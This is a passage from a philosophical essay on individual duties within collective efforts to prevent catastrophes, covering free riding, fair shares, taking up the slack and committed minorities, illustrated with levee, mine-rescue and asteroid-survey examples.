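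Nefsky also denies that taking part is enough by itself. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) and *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* (Nye, Youngman and Williams 2024) both describe a case in which three walkers meet two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One walker has a $5 bill, another has a $10 bill and the third has a quarter. The two bills buy three bars, and adding the quarter buys nothing more. By adding it, the third walker would be joining in, but that seems a very weak reason to add it.

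Kagan and Nefsky disagree about cases where the result is almost certain. At a helping rate of 90%, the chance that too few of the other 99 households help is about 1 in 500 trillion. Kagan would give that possibility practically no weight. Nefsky's condition, read literally, is met because failure is still possible, so one more household has a reason to help. Nye and colleagues argue that any such reason should be proportional to the expected benefit, whatever else a theory says about helping. Otherwise the theory gives no guidance to someone choosing between two good causes when one is far more likely to benefit from another helper. This seems right, and it brings Nefsky's advice much closer to Kagan's. Asker also objects that Nefsky's account fails the tests she set for rival theories, including that it find reasons strong enough to outweigh a minor inconvenience.

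### Fanciullo's machine

In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo tests Nefsky's account by replacing the other people in the desert example with a machine. The machine will pour either 9,999 pints into the cart or none, and nobody knows which. Adding one more pint seems pointless, because nobody would notice it among 9,999 others and it would do nothing alone. Yet the case seems to satisfy Nefsky's conditions, because the thirsty people might go without relief for lack of water.

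Nefsky could reply that a machine doesn't act, so the danger isn't that too few people will act. Fanciullo then imagines 9,999 machines, each as likely to add a pint as a person would be. If Nefsky's reply is right, a person has a reason to add water alongside 9,999 people but none alongside 9,999 machines, even if everyone else on Earth will die without the water. Fanciullo finds this implausible, since the extra pint would do the same thing in both cases.

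Fanciullo also imagines 9,999 people who don't want to help but may slip on a wet floor and spill their water into the cart. They are at least acting, so Nefsky's account seems to imply that one more person has a reason to help, but the case feels much more like the one with the machines. He suspects that what matters is whether the others intend to help, though he admits that he is relying on intuition and doesn't claim that there is a reason to help in any of these cases. He doesn't disagree with Nefsky about cases where others are certain to provide enough help, because she already counts further help as superfluous.

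The single machine is the most useful of these examples for thinking about catastrophic risks, because some of these risks depend mainly on one large decision. Suppose the levee needs a contractor with an excavator, who will either repair the whole bank or not come. Another villager with a shovel can't save the village if the contractor stays away and isn't needed if the contractor comes, so that villager might do more good by telephoning the contractor.

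## Can a person contribute without working on the risk directly?

A villager who never digs can still help to save the village by phoning a contractor, provided the contractor comes because of the call. *When to Start Saving the Planet?* (Hindriks, 2023) calls this an indirect contribution, because it works only through what somebody else then does. Digging is a direct contribution, because it strengthens the bank itself. If the contractor never comes, the call achieves nothing, even if it was sensible to make.

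Roughly, Hindriks counts an action as a contribution if it would complete a set of actions that is enough to produce the result but would not be enough without it. This test is generous. When 76 households dig and 60 are needed, all 76 pass, because each belongs to some group of exactly 60. A person can therefore contribute even when the outcome doesn't depend on them. Among people who do no direct work, how much the outcome depends on each person varies a good deal.

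### Paying and voting

Money can often replace labour. Suppose 55 households are digging an embankment, and a household too frail to join them hires five labourers from the next town. Together the diggers finish the embankment, which would not have happened without that household's money. A donor makes the difference as long as there is somebody to hire and nobody else would have paid.

Taxpayers contribute in the same way, but they are required to. The package of protective measures that Shulman and Thornley consider would cost each American at most about $1,200 over ten years, whether or not they had heard of it. One person's $1,200 would make almost no difference to whether the government went ahead, which depends far more on taxpayers together. Taxes help prevent pandemics only if the government spends some of the money on prevention.

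Some philosophers think that governments should fix large problems and that individuals should make them do it. Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, looked for a moral principle that would oblige individuals to cut their greenhouse gas emissions, and found none that he could defend. His example is driving a gas-guzzling car for fun on a Sunday. Global warming will happen whether or not one person takes the drive, and it won't happen unless many other people emit too. He allows that it would be morally better not to waste the petrol, but denies that anyone has to refrain. He thinks people must instead press their governments to act, and must work for candidates who would change the law.

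Freiman (2023) replies in *Is It All For Nothing?* that political acts are usually as futile as private ones. The chance that one vote decides an American presidential election is roughly 1 in 60 million, and a protest that sways a government would probably have swayed it with one fewer marcher. Voting well also takes effort, because a voter has to find out which policies would work and overcome the habit of reading the evidence to suit a favourite party. Freiman cites a 2009 poll in which only 24% of Americans knew the meaning of "cap and trade", a system of tradable limits on emissions.

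Budolfson, who agrees with Sinnott-Armstrong about emissions, defends treating politics differently with a story about a stampede that is killing innocent people. Anyone who stops running will be trampled, but everyone holds a button, and if more than half of them press it, the stampede ends harmlessly. It seems that everyone has a duty to press the button, even though nobody has to stop running. Freiman objects that the story leaves out the chance that one press will matter, and that pressing a button takes a second while casting an informed vote takes hours or days. He doubts that anyone would have a duty to spend a whole Saturday pressing the button for a 1 in 60 million chance of success. He takes no side on whether futility is a good excuse, and argues only that if it excuses people from cutting their emissions, it also excuses them from politics.

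That is a good reply to anyone who relies on futility alone. But on Kagan's reasoning, even a 1 in 60 million chance can be worth taking if enough is at stake. Shulman and Thornley's package would save 181,500 lives in expectation. If an election decided whether the country adopted it, each vote in favour would save about 0.003 lives, or one life for every 330 votes. No real election decides only one policy, and a vote for a candidate who made the package only 10% more likely would save a tenth as many lives. Even so, that could justify a few hours of reading. Freiman compares neglecting to vote with flying a helicopter for fun, which is permissible despite a tiny chance of crashing into a school assembly. The comparison is weaker when there is a tiny chance of a disaster that could kill billions.

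Political and private acts can also differ in how likely they are to work. Hindriks, in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, points out that if a government is already leaning towards a ban on driving for fun, a few more campaigners might secure it, while one person leaving the car at home would achieve almost nothing. In that case a person could have a duty to campaign but no duty to stop driving. Whether this is true of a particular danger is a factual question that Freiman's argument can't settle.

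Cripps (2020), in *Individual Climate Justice Duties*, also gives priority to promoting collective action, but she means much more than voting. She thinks people should join forces with others who already care, as far as they can without unreasonable sacrifice, and choose their part by looking at what the rest are doing. In her example, a storm is due tomorrow, 50 people are stranded on an island, and 20 on the mainland want to rescue them. One big boat offers the best chance, but in some weather only small boats could make the crossing. Each rescuer should work out how the group could best divide the work and where their own skills fit, allow for others' likely mistakes, and switch if the facts change. Someone well suited to repairing the big boat should prepare a small one if everyone else is working on the big one. Someone who gets violently seasick needn't sail, but could presumably help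 with the equipment.

Cripps admits that working all this out could take more effort than we can reasonably ask of anyone. She suggests relying on groups that have already compared the options. One member of a team of 20 also has a much better chance of affecting the result than one voter among millions, so her advice partly avoids Freiman's objection.

### Getting other people to act

When too few people are willing to help, preventing a harm takes two steps. Hindriks calls the first "activation", which means making other people willing to contribute, and the second "prevention". He describes three ways to activate people.

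Signalling means showing that one is willing to act, for example by signing a petition or joining a boycott. People who see the signal learn that more of their neighbours are willing than they had thought, and may decide that helping is worthwhile. Persuasion means giving someone reasons and answering their objections. Moralising means creating a norm against something people used to accept, as has happened with smoking. Those who start such a norm usually follow it strictly, praise others who do the same and disapprove of those who don't.

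A successful recruiter can matter much more than one digger. If 50 households are already working on the levee, someone who brings in ten more has supplied all the help that was still needed. But if those ten would have come anyway, the recruiter has added nothing, and it can be hard to tell whether they would have.

Hindriks argues that activators are more convincing when they do the direct work too. Suppose a guest at a party urges you to give up your gas guzzler, and you have just seen him arrive in an SUV. He says he will give up his own once enough other people are willing to do the same. His position is consistent, but he probably won't persuade you. A person who runs towards a drowning swimmer starts the rescue and also shows others on the beach that it has started. If others are likely to follow and form a human chain, Hindriks thinks the person may have a duty to run for both reasons.

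Johnson (2003), in *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons*, gives similar advice. He doesn't think it is really hypocritical to campaign for a rule before following it, but enough people disagree that a campaigner may have to make the sacrifice first. He adds that people who change their own lives early find out what works. For instance, those who have lived without a car may know best where a town most needs buses.

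How much sacrifice an example should show depends on the audience. According to Cripps, a government deciding whether voters would accept an expensive law may be convinced only by people who already make real sacrifices. Neighbours are more likely to copy a change that looks easy and pleasant. She cites a study in which appeals to taste or trendiness were better at persuading people to eat insects than appeals to health or the environment.

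These examples all involve things most people could do themselves, and the charge of hypocrisy seems to depend on that. A healthy villager who goes door to door recruiting diggers will soon have to explain why he isn't digging. Few people would ask a baker who campaigns for pandemic research why she isn't doing the research. She may still need to show she is serious, but she can do that by giving money or time.

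### Standing ready and holding back

People who stand ready to help can reduce a risk even if they never have to act. Suppose the levee needs 60 households, exactly 60 promise to dig, and each has a 1% chance of falling ill on the day. The chance that at least one drops out and the levee fails is 45%. If three more households are sure to come when called, the levee fails only if four or more of the 60 drop out, and the chance falls to about 0.3%. More than half the time nobody falls ill and the reserves stay at home, but having them still makes the village much safer. Cripps's small boats are also a reserve, since nobody will need them in good weather.

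Being ready to help is useful only if the readiness is real and other people know about it. Organisers can't plan on help from a household that would come if asked but has told nobody and owns no shovel. The same goes for someone who intends to help with a pandemic "if it gets serious" but has learned no useful skill.

Holding back can matter even more. A laboratory that decides not to make a dangerous virus removes a risk that nobody else could remove for it. A government that resists acting alone may spare everyone the effects of its misjudgement, the danger described by the unilateralist's curse. The political theorist Elizabeth Kahn argues that people have a duty to help build institutions that will reliably prevent such harms in the long term, and a duty meanwhile to avoid actions that are likely to combine with other people's to cause serious harm soon, when restraint could help prevent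 it.

In some cases, though, other people undo the restraint. Johnson discusses herders who share a pasture too small for all their animals. A herder who adds a sheep gets the whole benefit but shares the damage with everyone. One who removes a sheep bears the whole loss, and the neighbours' sheep can eat the grass it leaves. Johnson therefore thinks a herder's duty is to work for an agreement that limits everyone's herd, and then to keep to it. Organisers face free riders too, but nobody can use the results of their work to put more sheep on the pasture. Organisers can also talk to the other herders, who learn very little when someone silently removes a sheep.

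Johnson accepts that emissions are different in one respect, because a person who emits less carbon dioxide doesn't give anyone else a reason to emit more. *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms* (2024) goes further and uses Cripps's own theory to argue that people should cut their emissions as a way of leaving the group that does the damage.

Restraint counts as a contribution only for someone who could have done the harm. A person without a laboratory, for example, does not help prevent pandemics by not releasing a virus.

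### When does a person have a duty to contribute?

Being able to contribute doesn't mean a person is obliged to. Hindriks compares three conditions a person might have to meet before a harm gives them a duty to act.

The strictest view is that a person has a duty to prevent a harm only if they know they control whether it happens. If a vault needs two keys and one person has already turned theirs, the holder of the second key has control. Hardly anyone has that kind of control over a catastrophe, so on this view hardly anyone has a duty to prevent one. Hindriks argues against Sinnott-Armstrong that if a lack of control excuses the Sunday driver, it also excuses the campaigner, who doesn't control an election, and sometimes even a government, because preventing some harms takes several governments.

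A weaker condition for a duty to act is that the person knows they can *help* to prevent the harm. But someone helps to save a swimmer only if the swimmer survives, and people joining a human chain rarely know whether it will reach far enough. Under this condition, those who don't know would have no duty to join, which seems wrong.

Hindriks's own condition is that the prospect of helping must be good enough. A person has a duty to do something about a harm when four things are true.

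1. Doing it would raise the chance of preventing the harm by enough to matter.
2. The chance of preventing the harm, with this person's help, would be high enough.
3. The person has adequate reason to believe both of these things.
4. The person has no excuse or justification that cancels the duty.

What counts as "enough" depends on how bad the harm is and how much the action demands. People may give up after an hour of searching a shopping mall for a child's lost teddy bear. But if the child is missing, the same small chance of success is a reason to keep looking. The third clause doesn't excuse people who haven't bothered to find out, because Hindriks thinks a person can have adequate reason to believe something without having noticed it.

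Suppose only 30 households are willing to mend the levee. One more digger would barely change the odds, and the bank would almost certainly fail anyway, so the first two clauses both rule out a duty to dig. In a smaller example from Hindriks, three hikers meet a fourth who is dying of thirst and needs all the water they have left. If one of the three, Aiko, flatly refuses to give his, the other two have no duty to give theirs, because their water alone can't save her. Aiko still has a duty, since the others would give their water if he gave his.

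But suppose Aiko refuses because he thinks the water would only prolong her suffering, and one of the others is a doctor who knows this is false. The doctor should then try to change his mind. Similarly, a householder might have no duty to dig beside 30 others but a duty to find 30 more, if the attempt is likely enough to succeed. So someone can be obliged to contribute indirectly before they are obliged to contribute directly.

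Now suppose about 90 households are sure to dig. The levee will almost certainly hold, so the second clause is easily met, but the first is not, because one more digger would add too little to be worth the effort. In Hindriks's example, water from any three of a thousand hikers would probably save a thirsty person, and water from any seven certainly would. If the hikers must all decide at once and can't coordinate, he thinks all thousand should give their water. If they wear numbered T-shirts and exactly seven have the number 7, those seven can tell the job is theirs, and the other 993 may keep their water. So having many potential helpers doesn't excuse anyone until there is some way to tell who will act.

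The second clause is harder to defend than the first. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point does as much good when survival is unlikely as when it is almost certain, so it is hard to see why only people with good odds should have a duty to do it. Hindriks can reply that the threshold falls as the harm gets worse. But he says a general account can't specify how far, and for the largest harms it may fall almost to zero. If his account applies to existential risks, it would excuse few people on the grounds that their help was too small. It would excuse many more because helping would be too great a burden or because they had no good reason to think it would work.

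### "I will if you will"

Many people say they would help if others did. In *Excused by the unwillingness of others?*, Goodin thinks this can be a good excuse, but only for someone who means it. When a job needs two neighbours and one refuses, the other is excused if he really would have done his part. If both are unwilling, neither can use the other as an excuse.

Promises of this kind can fail even when both neighbours are sincere. If each says only "I will if you will," both can keep their word by staying at home, because neither has promised to go first. Goodin therefore has each add a second promise, "I will if (you will if I will)." This promise depends on the other's first promise rather than on their action. Since each has already made that first promise, both conditions are met and both neighbours are committed.

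The philosophers Stephanie Collins and Holly Lawford-Smith apply a similar idea to large groups. In Hindriks's summary, they hold that people who are willing to act if enough others will should signal this to one another, and that they must act once enough have signalled. Hindriks sees a puzzle in Collins's version. If the exchanged promises help to create the duty, nobody has a duty to make the first promise. He thinks Collins can solve this with another of Goodin's ideas, that a person who has a duty to act if some condition is met also has a duty to try to bring that condition about.

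When people offer to help only if others do, the exact condition matters a great deal. If all hundred households say "I'll dig once 59 others are digging", nobody starts, though all are willing. If they instead say "I'll dig once 59 others have signed the same pledge", the sixtieth signature commits all sixty signers.

Even a well-designed pledge can take too long. Suppose the levee would take one household 600 days to finish, the flood will come in twelve days, and organisers can sign up twelve households a day. They get the sixtieth signature on the fifth day. If everyone waits until then, the 60 households have eight days left and do only 480 days of work, so the village floods. If each household starts on the day it signs, the same 60 households do all 600 days of work and finish the levee just in time.

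The first twelve households have to begin without knowing whether the others will sign. Hindriks thinks they can have a duty to do so if the prospects are good enough, just as a baker with a tight deadline should start on a wedding cake before the decoration arrives. A person who insists on certainty first may be sincere and still help make the project fail.

### People who do none of these things

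Some people don't pay for the work, press for it, recruit anyone or stand by to help, and have no dangerous project to give up. They may be right to be confident that others will avert the disaster, but their confidence doesn't help avert it. The village would have been in just as much danger if one of their houses had stood empty all year. They stay dry only because the levee is a public good, which protects everyone in the village whether or not they contributed.

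People who do nothing fail even Hindriks's generous test, because no group of helpers would fall short without them. A seventy-sixth household that digs does pass, because it belongs to some group of 60 that would have fallen short without it.

Ordinary work sometimes helps avert a risk, because the people who work on the risk directly depend on farmers, bakers and bus drivers. If the village has a single bakery and the diggers would go hungry without it, the baker is in the same position as the cook who feeds them. Usually, though, the diggers could buy their bread elsewhere, and the baker would have baked just as much if nobody had been mending the levee. If that counts as helping, the baker also helps everyone else who eats the bread, including a neighbour who is digging holes in the levee.

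Doing nothing could make others slower to act, because a household that visibly carries on as normal may reassure its neighbours.

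## Is it unfair to leave the work to others?

A household that sleeps while 75 others mend the levee doesn't make the flooding worse for anyone, but the neighbours will probably still resent it. According to Morgan-Knapp, in *Fairness, Individuality, and Free Riding*, most theorists now think that free riding on other people's contributions is unfair. They agree less on why it is unfair when the benefit would arrive without the free rider's help.

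### Harmless free riding

Cullity (1995), in *Moral Free Riding*, starts with the example of a town that trusts bus passengers to buy a ticket before they travel. If one passenger rides without paying and the bus has spare seats, nobody loses anything, yet most people would call this unfair.

The free rider might do a little expected harm, because each person who doesn't pay leaves more for the others to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this explanation too weak, since in a large group the expected harm is tiny and most innocent acts carry some small risk. That objection seems right about buses but less so about levees. If a levee repair takes 600 days of work and 75 households share it equally, each does eight days. One more household would save the others almost eight days in total. If it stays out, the others do that work, spread too thinly for any of them to notice.

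The more common explanation is that free riders take a privilege while relying on others not to take it. The passenger relies on others to pay, because the buses would stop if everyone rode free. Similarly, a household that stays in bed relies on at least 60 others not to use the same excuse. The unfairness seems to come from households exempting themselves, because no digger would have a complaint if the village had drawn lots to choose the 40 households it could spare.

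### Benefits nobody asked for

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that people can't put others in their debt by forcing benefits on them, for example by throwing books into their houses and then demanding payment. In Cullity's version, elves repair the shoes a man has left outside overnight, then send him a bill. He can fairly refuse to pay, even if the repair was worth the money.

A household could likewise object that it never asked for the levee. Nozick's critics reply with the example of a village that needs a fence against tigers. A villager who won't help collect the wood does seem unfair, even though the fence will protect him whether he likes it or not. The fence is worth far more to each villager than their share of the work, and nobody can build it only for those who want it, whereas the elves could have asked first.

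Cullity doesn't think this last difference can be the full explanation, since a bus company could keep non-payers off its buses and fare-dodging is still unfair. He proposes that a person may refuse a demand for payment if honouring it, along with every other demand that in fairness deserves the same treatment, would leave practically everyone worse off. Paying the elves would mean paying for every unrequested service that was worth its price, which would impoverish people. But suppose all the fishermen on a lake except one agree to stop polluting it and help clean it up, and they ask the last one to join them. If everyone met that demand and others like it, each person would make a modest sacrifice to protect everybody's livelihood. Cullity therefore thinks the last fisherman is being unfair if he refuses, even if his own pollution is too slight to hurt the fish.

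The levee passes this test, and watching for new diseases probably does too. A ban on a line of research is a harder case, because Cullity's principle applies only to benefits that are worth what people give up for them, and people may disagree about whether the ban is worth it. Even if refusing to help is unfair, it doesn't follow that others may use force. The villagers might have to build their fence without the man's help, though they could still think badly of him.

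### When another helper isn't needed

Answering a question about voting, Thomas Pogge (2010) suggested on the website AskPhilosophers that when many members of a group are making a moral effort to prevent some harm, each member has a moral reason to do a fair share. He made an exception for members who have conclusive reason, and not just a hunch, to think that enough others are already acting and that their own effort would add nothing.

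The exception may also excuse too many people. A seventy-sixth household can't make a finished levee safer, but it can take over a shift from someone who is tired. A second country has no reason to build a spare asteroid defence, but it could help pay for the first. For the purpose of fairness, help is wasted only if it neither improves the result nor reduces what others have to contribute.

People can free ride only if someone else contributes. The Stanford Encyclopedia therefore raises the disturbing possibility that people who are all equally unwilling to help might bring a catastrophe on themselves without wronging one another. Real catastrophes would rarely fit this description, because they would also kill children, who had no chance to help, and in most cases some people would have worked in vain to prevent them and lost everything too.

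### People who see no danger

Two people might stay at home, one because she thinks the levee is sound and the other because he thinks it is failing but expects his neighbours to mend it. He fits the description of a free rider exactly, because he believes the work is worth doing and knows that others are giving their time to it, but doesn't help. She benefits just as much, but she doesn't see herself as relying on anyone.

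Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, uses a test from the philosophers David Brink and Dana Nelkin, under which people deserve blame only if they had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. They must have been able to recognise the wrong, able to act on that knowledge, and free from duress. Finley thinks most people meet the first two conditions for ordinary rescues, because information about those in need is easy to find. Catastrophic risks are often harder to assess. A householder can go and look at the bank, but can't check the chance of an engineered pandemic that way, and may find that experts disagree about it.

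So the unconcerned person often has an excuse that the concerned person lacks. This seems to reward people for not looking into things, so the excuse should fail for someone who suspected a danger and avoided finding out. Hindriks's account of when people have a duty to help would also imply this. Even a good excuse removes only the blame, because somebody else still has to do the unconcerned woman's share of the digging.

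### Taking up the slack

Suppose ten miners are trapped in separate tunnels and freeing each one takes ten hours of digging. Ten people are at the surface, so each person's fair share is ten hours. Four of them go home. Do the remaining six each owe ten hours, or more?

| People who dig | Miners freed if each digs ten hours | Hours each must dig to free all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 6 | 16 hours 40 minutes |
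| 2 | 2 | 50 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 |

Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, holds that the duty to help people belongs to everyone together, and that each person owes only what they would owe if everybody complied. In the mine example, that limit is ten hours, which leaves four miners underground. David Miller, who poses the general problem in *Taking up the slack?* (2013), also defends a limit of this kind. On Kugelberg and Stemplowska's account of his reasoning in *Partial Compliance Theory*, the four who left are moral agents, unlike a fallen tree blocking the path, so they are responsible for their own failure and others shouldn't have to make up for it.

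Leaving four men to die for the sake of 6 hours and 40 minutes each sounds monstrous, and it isn't clear that Murphy or Miller would accept it. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, considers two passers-by who could each save one of two drowning children at little cost. One refuses, and Horton reports that on Murphy's view the other needn't save the second child. But Kugelberg and Stemplowska say Murphy thinks his principle may not apply in some special emergencies, and that Miller recognises a humanitarian obligation in such cases, though not a duty of justice. The dispute may therefore matter less for a single accident than for dangers that go on year after year, as most catastrophic risks do.

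*Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972) had already answered the argument for fair shares. Writing about refugees in Bengal, Singer imagined someone reasoning that if everyone in similar circumstances gave £5, there would be enough, so nobody has to give more than £5. He replies that the premise is hypothetical, and when others don't give, a person who gives more than £5 prevents more suffering than one who stops there. He accepts that what others actually give matters, so anyone who gives late, knowing how much is still missing, needn't give more than that. Singer would therefore let a householder stay in bed if 75 others are certain to finish the levee, but not merely because they ought to finish it.

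The blog post *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) argues that if it is unfair for six people to have to dig longer because four went home, it is far more unfair for four miners to die for the same reason. A commenter there raised a problem for Murphy's view that is especially serious for man-made dangers. If everyone in Nazi Germany had behaved as they should, there would have been no Holocaust to resist, so the view seems to imply that ordinary Germans owed no sacrifice to stop it. The same problem arises with an engineered virus, which nobody would release if everyone complied. Murphy treats the duty not to harm people separately from the duty to help them, so he could reply that we should take the danger as given and divide up only the work of meeting it.

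Kugelberg and Stemplowska also doubt that each person's share can stay fixed. If one strong swimmer saves ten drowning children before the other nine adults move, those nine have nobody left to save, so their duty has changed because of what someone else did. If other people's efforts can shrink a person's duty, it is hard to see why their failures could never enlarge it.

Horton agrees that asking people to do more than their share is unfair, but thinks the objection gets stronger as the extra burden grows. An extra 6 hours and 40 minutes can't outweigh four lives. An extra 90 hours for a lone digger is a more serious complaint, though it probably still doesn't outweigh nine lives. In *The weight of fairness*, Bajaj (2019) also defends weighing unfairness against the good that extra work would do.

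Finley leans more towards Anja Karnein's view that the unfairness doesn't reduce what anyone owes the people in danger. On her view, it counts against the shirkers instead, for example by affecting what compensation they owe to those who did their work. This seems the better view, because the miners did nothing to weaken their claim to be helped.

### Burden dumping

Finley himself argues that people who shirk wrong both the people they should have helped and whoever has to do more as a result. He calls the second wrong burden dumping. If six people free all ten miners, each of the four who left has dumped ten hours of work on the six diggers, or an hour and 40 minutes per digger. Everyone's rescue doesn't cancel this wrong, or the miners' complaint that four people ignored a duty to them.

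His real-world example is the rescue of migrants in the Mediterranean. After a boat carrying about 500 migrants sank off Lampedusa in 2013, killing more than 300, the Italian navy ran a rescue programme credited with saving some 200,000 people in a year. Italy found the cost too high and asked the rest of the European Union to share it. The EU replaced the programme with one that critics said put border control ahead of rescue. Italy's complaint of unfair treatment could be justified even if Italy had a duty to keep rescuing people.

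Finley points out that "expecting" others to help can mean predicting that they will or holding that they are required to. The four people who went home may have predicted correctly that the other six would stay. Their leaving gives the six more to do, but the four are still responsible for their own share of the digging.

A shirker can answer that he didn't add to anyone's work. Suppose four of the ten people leave, and nobody can dig for more than 14 hours. The six who stay can dig for 84 hours in total, enough to free eight miners. If one of the four had stayed, the seven could have freed a ninth, but they would all still have had to dig for 14 hours. Each of the four can therefore say, "The other three were leaving, so my help wouldn't have lightened your load." Yet if all four had stayed, everyone would have gone home after ten hours.

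Finley's reply is close to Goodin's point that two unwilling neighbours can't use each other as an excuse. In Finley's example, a poisoned man needs an antidote with two ingredients, each useless alone, and Jones and Smith have one each. If Jones offers hers and Smith refuses, only Smith is to blame, but if neither offers, both are. In the same way, the shirker at the mine could have done his share, and his unwillingness is part of why the others were overworked. This makes him blameworthy, but it may be a stretch to say he personally imposed hours that the others would have worked even if he had been there.

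People can't work on every danger, and Finley lets them choose which to work on. If France does its fair share by joining a Bulgarian rescue effort, Italy's burden stays the same, but Italy no longer has a complaint against France. By this reasoning, someone who spends her spare time on malaria isn't free riding on the people who work to prevent nuclear war.

### If preventing catastrophe came before everything

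The best case for allowing people to abstain starts from how much could be at stake. If any extra hour of work might slightly lower the chance of extinction, an hour spent on music or with friends looks hard to justify. *The Tyranny of Existential Risk* (2024), a blog post, calls this demand "nearly crippling". Singer accepted a similar demand in the case of famine, writing that people ought to work full time to relieve great suffering, with allowance for exhaustion.

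That allowance doesn't help much. The blog post considers defending friendship and love as ways to keep people productive, but describes this defense as bleak. The defense would also fail if the disaster were close, because there would be no later productivity to gain.

*The moral demands of affluence* (Murphy and Driver, 2007) discusses a deeper objection, that an extreme demand undercuts itself. Part of the reason for saving a life is that the person can go on to have projects and relationships. If it were wrong for the rescuer to have these, it is hard to see why they would be a good reason to rescue anyone else. A defender of the demand could say that they are wrong only during an emergency, as it would be wrong to finish dinner while a neighbour's house burned. But a house fire ends, whereas if every generation faces some risk of extinction, every generation would have to put off its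 own projects and relationships to protect those of the next.

This argument strongly supports letting people do other things, but it gives much weaker support for doing nothing, because most people can contribute something and still have a life. Shulman and Thornley's package of protective measures would cost each American at most about $120 a year for ten years. If only one American in a hundred paid, each of them would have to pay up to $12,000 a year to cover the whole cost. Most of that burden would come from other people's failure to pay. Murphy would call this the real problem, because he thinks morality asks too much only of those who comply when others don't.

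Some philosophers think the duty itself allows people some freedom to abstain. S. Andrew Schroeder proposes that groups rather than individuals hold duties such as helping people in need, which leaves each member some latitude. Morgan-Knapp worries that duties to contribute can push people into conventional lives, and thinks rules of fairness exist to keep people from treating one another with disrespect. On that view, a composer who never joins the digging but thanks the diggers and pays for their lunch might not be acting unfairly, though one who laughs at them for bothering would be.

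### Fair shares when few people have the skills

Dividing the work into equal hours makes no sense when only a few people can do it. Finley lets ability affect each person's share, so someone who can save two drowning children as easily as another swimmer can save one should save two, because the effort is the same. But special skill can also mean a bigger sacrifice, and Murphy's earlier *Fair Morality* counts this as a source of unfairness because it can happen even when everyone does their part.

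Suppose only two of the ten people at the mine can operate the drill, and they work 50 hours each, 40 more than an equal share. The other eight can make up for those 80 extra hours by giving ten hours each, for example by looking after the drillers' children or earning money to pay the drillers. Much real protective work is already shared roughly like this. A virologist on a good salary may be giving up very little, and the burden falls mainly on whoever pays the salary.

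Many people can therefore do their fair share by giving money, and Finley says that duties to rescue often require no more than giving to an effective organisation. But a citizen can't pay for a 330-millionth share of a government programme that doesn't exist, and may have to press the government to create one. Finley suggests telling governments that their inaction forces unfair burdens on citizens, and he counts having to complain as one of those burdens.

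How much pressing for action is enough depends on the effort it takes. If a person's fair share would be several days' work, a signature that takes a minute isn't enough. Voting is a special case, because nobody can vote twice to make up for a neighbour who stayed at home. Finley concludes that non-voters don't shift burdens onto voters, though they can still deserve blame for a bad result.

### Responsibility without causing the outcome

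If too few people act and the disaster happens, each person who did not help can say that one more helper would have changed nothing. Persson and Savulescu (2012), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, deny that this removes responsibility. They imagine a machine that will kill a man, Vic, if at least 51 of 100 voters choose his death. It collects all the votes, shuffles them and counts until it finds 51 for one side. Seventy-five people vote to kill him, so it never counts 24 of their votes. Those 24 votes did nothing to cause his death, but Persson and Savulescu think the 24 voters are just as responsible as the other 51.

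They say the same of herders who each let their animals graze too much on a shared pasture. On this view, if 45 households dig and the levee fails, each of the 55 absent households can be responsible, even though any one of them joining alone would only have raised the number of diggers to 46.

The voting case is more convincing than the levee case, because the 24 voters wanted Vic dead, while a householder who stays in bed doesn't want a flood. Persson and Savulescu can partly account for this difference, because they base responsibility on what people intended and believed, or could be expected to believe. On their view, a householder who had good evidence that 70 others were coming is much less to blame than one who knew that hardly anyone was coming.

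Their view also applies to praise, so the seventy-sixth digger deserves as much credit as the others.

Persson and Savulescu doubt that fairness will persuade many people when the group is very large. They think that once each person's effect is too small to notice, the only reason left to cooperate is that it would be unfair to live off other people's sacrifices. People feel this less strongly when strangers make the sacrifices.

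## How much can a committed minority achieve while most people stand by?

Appeals to fairness may not move many people in a very large group, but preventing a disaster doesn't always take many people. A committed minority is a small group that holds to a position, or keeps contributing, whatever the majority does. It can do the protective work itself, as when ten households hire an excavator to mend the levee. It can also change what the majority does, as when ten households start digging and fifty others join them. These two approaches can require vastly different numbers of people, so evidence about how many one needs is a poor guide to how many the other needs.

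### When a few people do the work

A few small teams of astronomers did most of the searching for near-Earth asteroids big enough to cause a global catastrophe. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the asteroids that size, meaning at least a kilometre across, and in 2011 it announced that astronomers had passed that target. The search cost a few million dollars a year. None of the asteroids they found looks likely to hit the Earth in the next century. Much of the danger lay in not knowing what was coming, and although searching can't deflect an asteroid, astronomers would now probably have decades of warning about most large ones. Billions of people are safer as a result, though hardly any of them contributed more than a little tax.

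So few people were enough partly because a list of asteroids costs the same whether it protects a thousand people or eight billion. Economists call this jointness of supply. *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (Oliver and Marwell, 1988) argues that a larger group is more likely to get such a good, because it has more members who might be unusually keen or rich. It may even need fewer contributors than a small group.

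In one example, the users of a shared computer want a $125 program, and the average user would give $5. If everyone would give $5, buying the program takes 25 people, however many users there are. But if some would give more than others, the most generous can cover the cost between them, and a larger group has more very generous members.

| Users | Everyone would give $5 | Amounts vary a little | A few would give far more |
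|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 contributors | 20 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 17 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 16 | 7 |

These are the smallest numbers of users who could pay, not a forecast of how many will. The example leaves out the problem of organising the payments, and a generous user might still wait to see whether someone else pays first.

The advantage of size also disappears when the cost rises with the number of people who benefit. Designing a vaccine costs about the same for a small country as for the whole world, but each extra person adds to the cost of making and delivering it. A small group might therefore be able to pay for the design but not the doses. Oliver and Marwell make a similar point about pollution. The cost of cleaning it up rises with the number of polluters, but the cost of campaigning for a law that makes polluters clean up after themselves does not. A minority that can't afford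 the protective work may still be able to afford the campaign.

### Paying to get started

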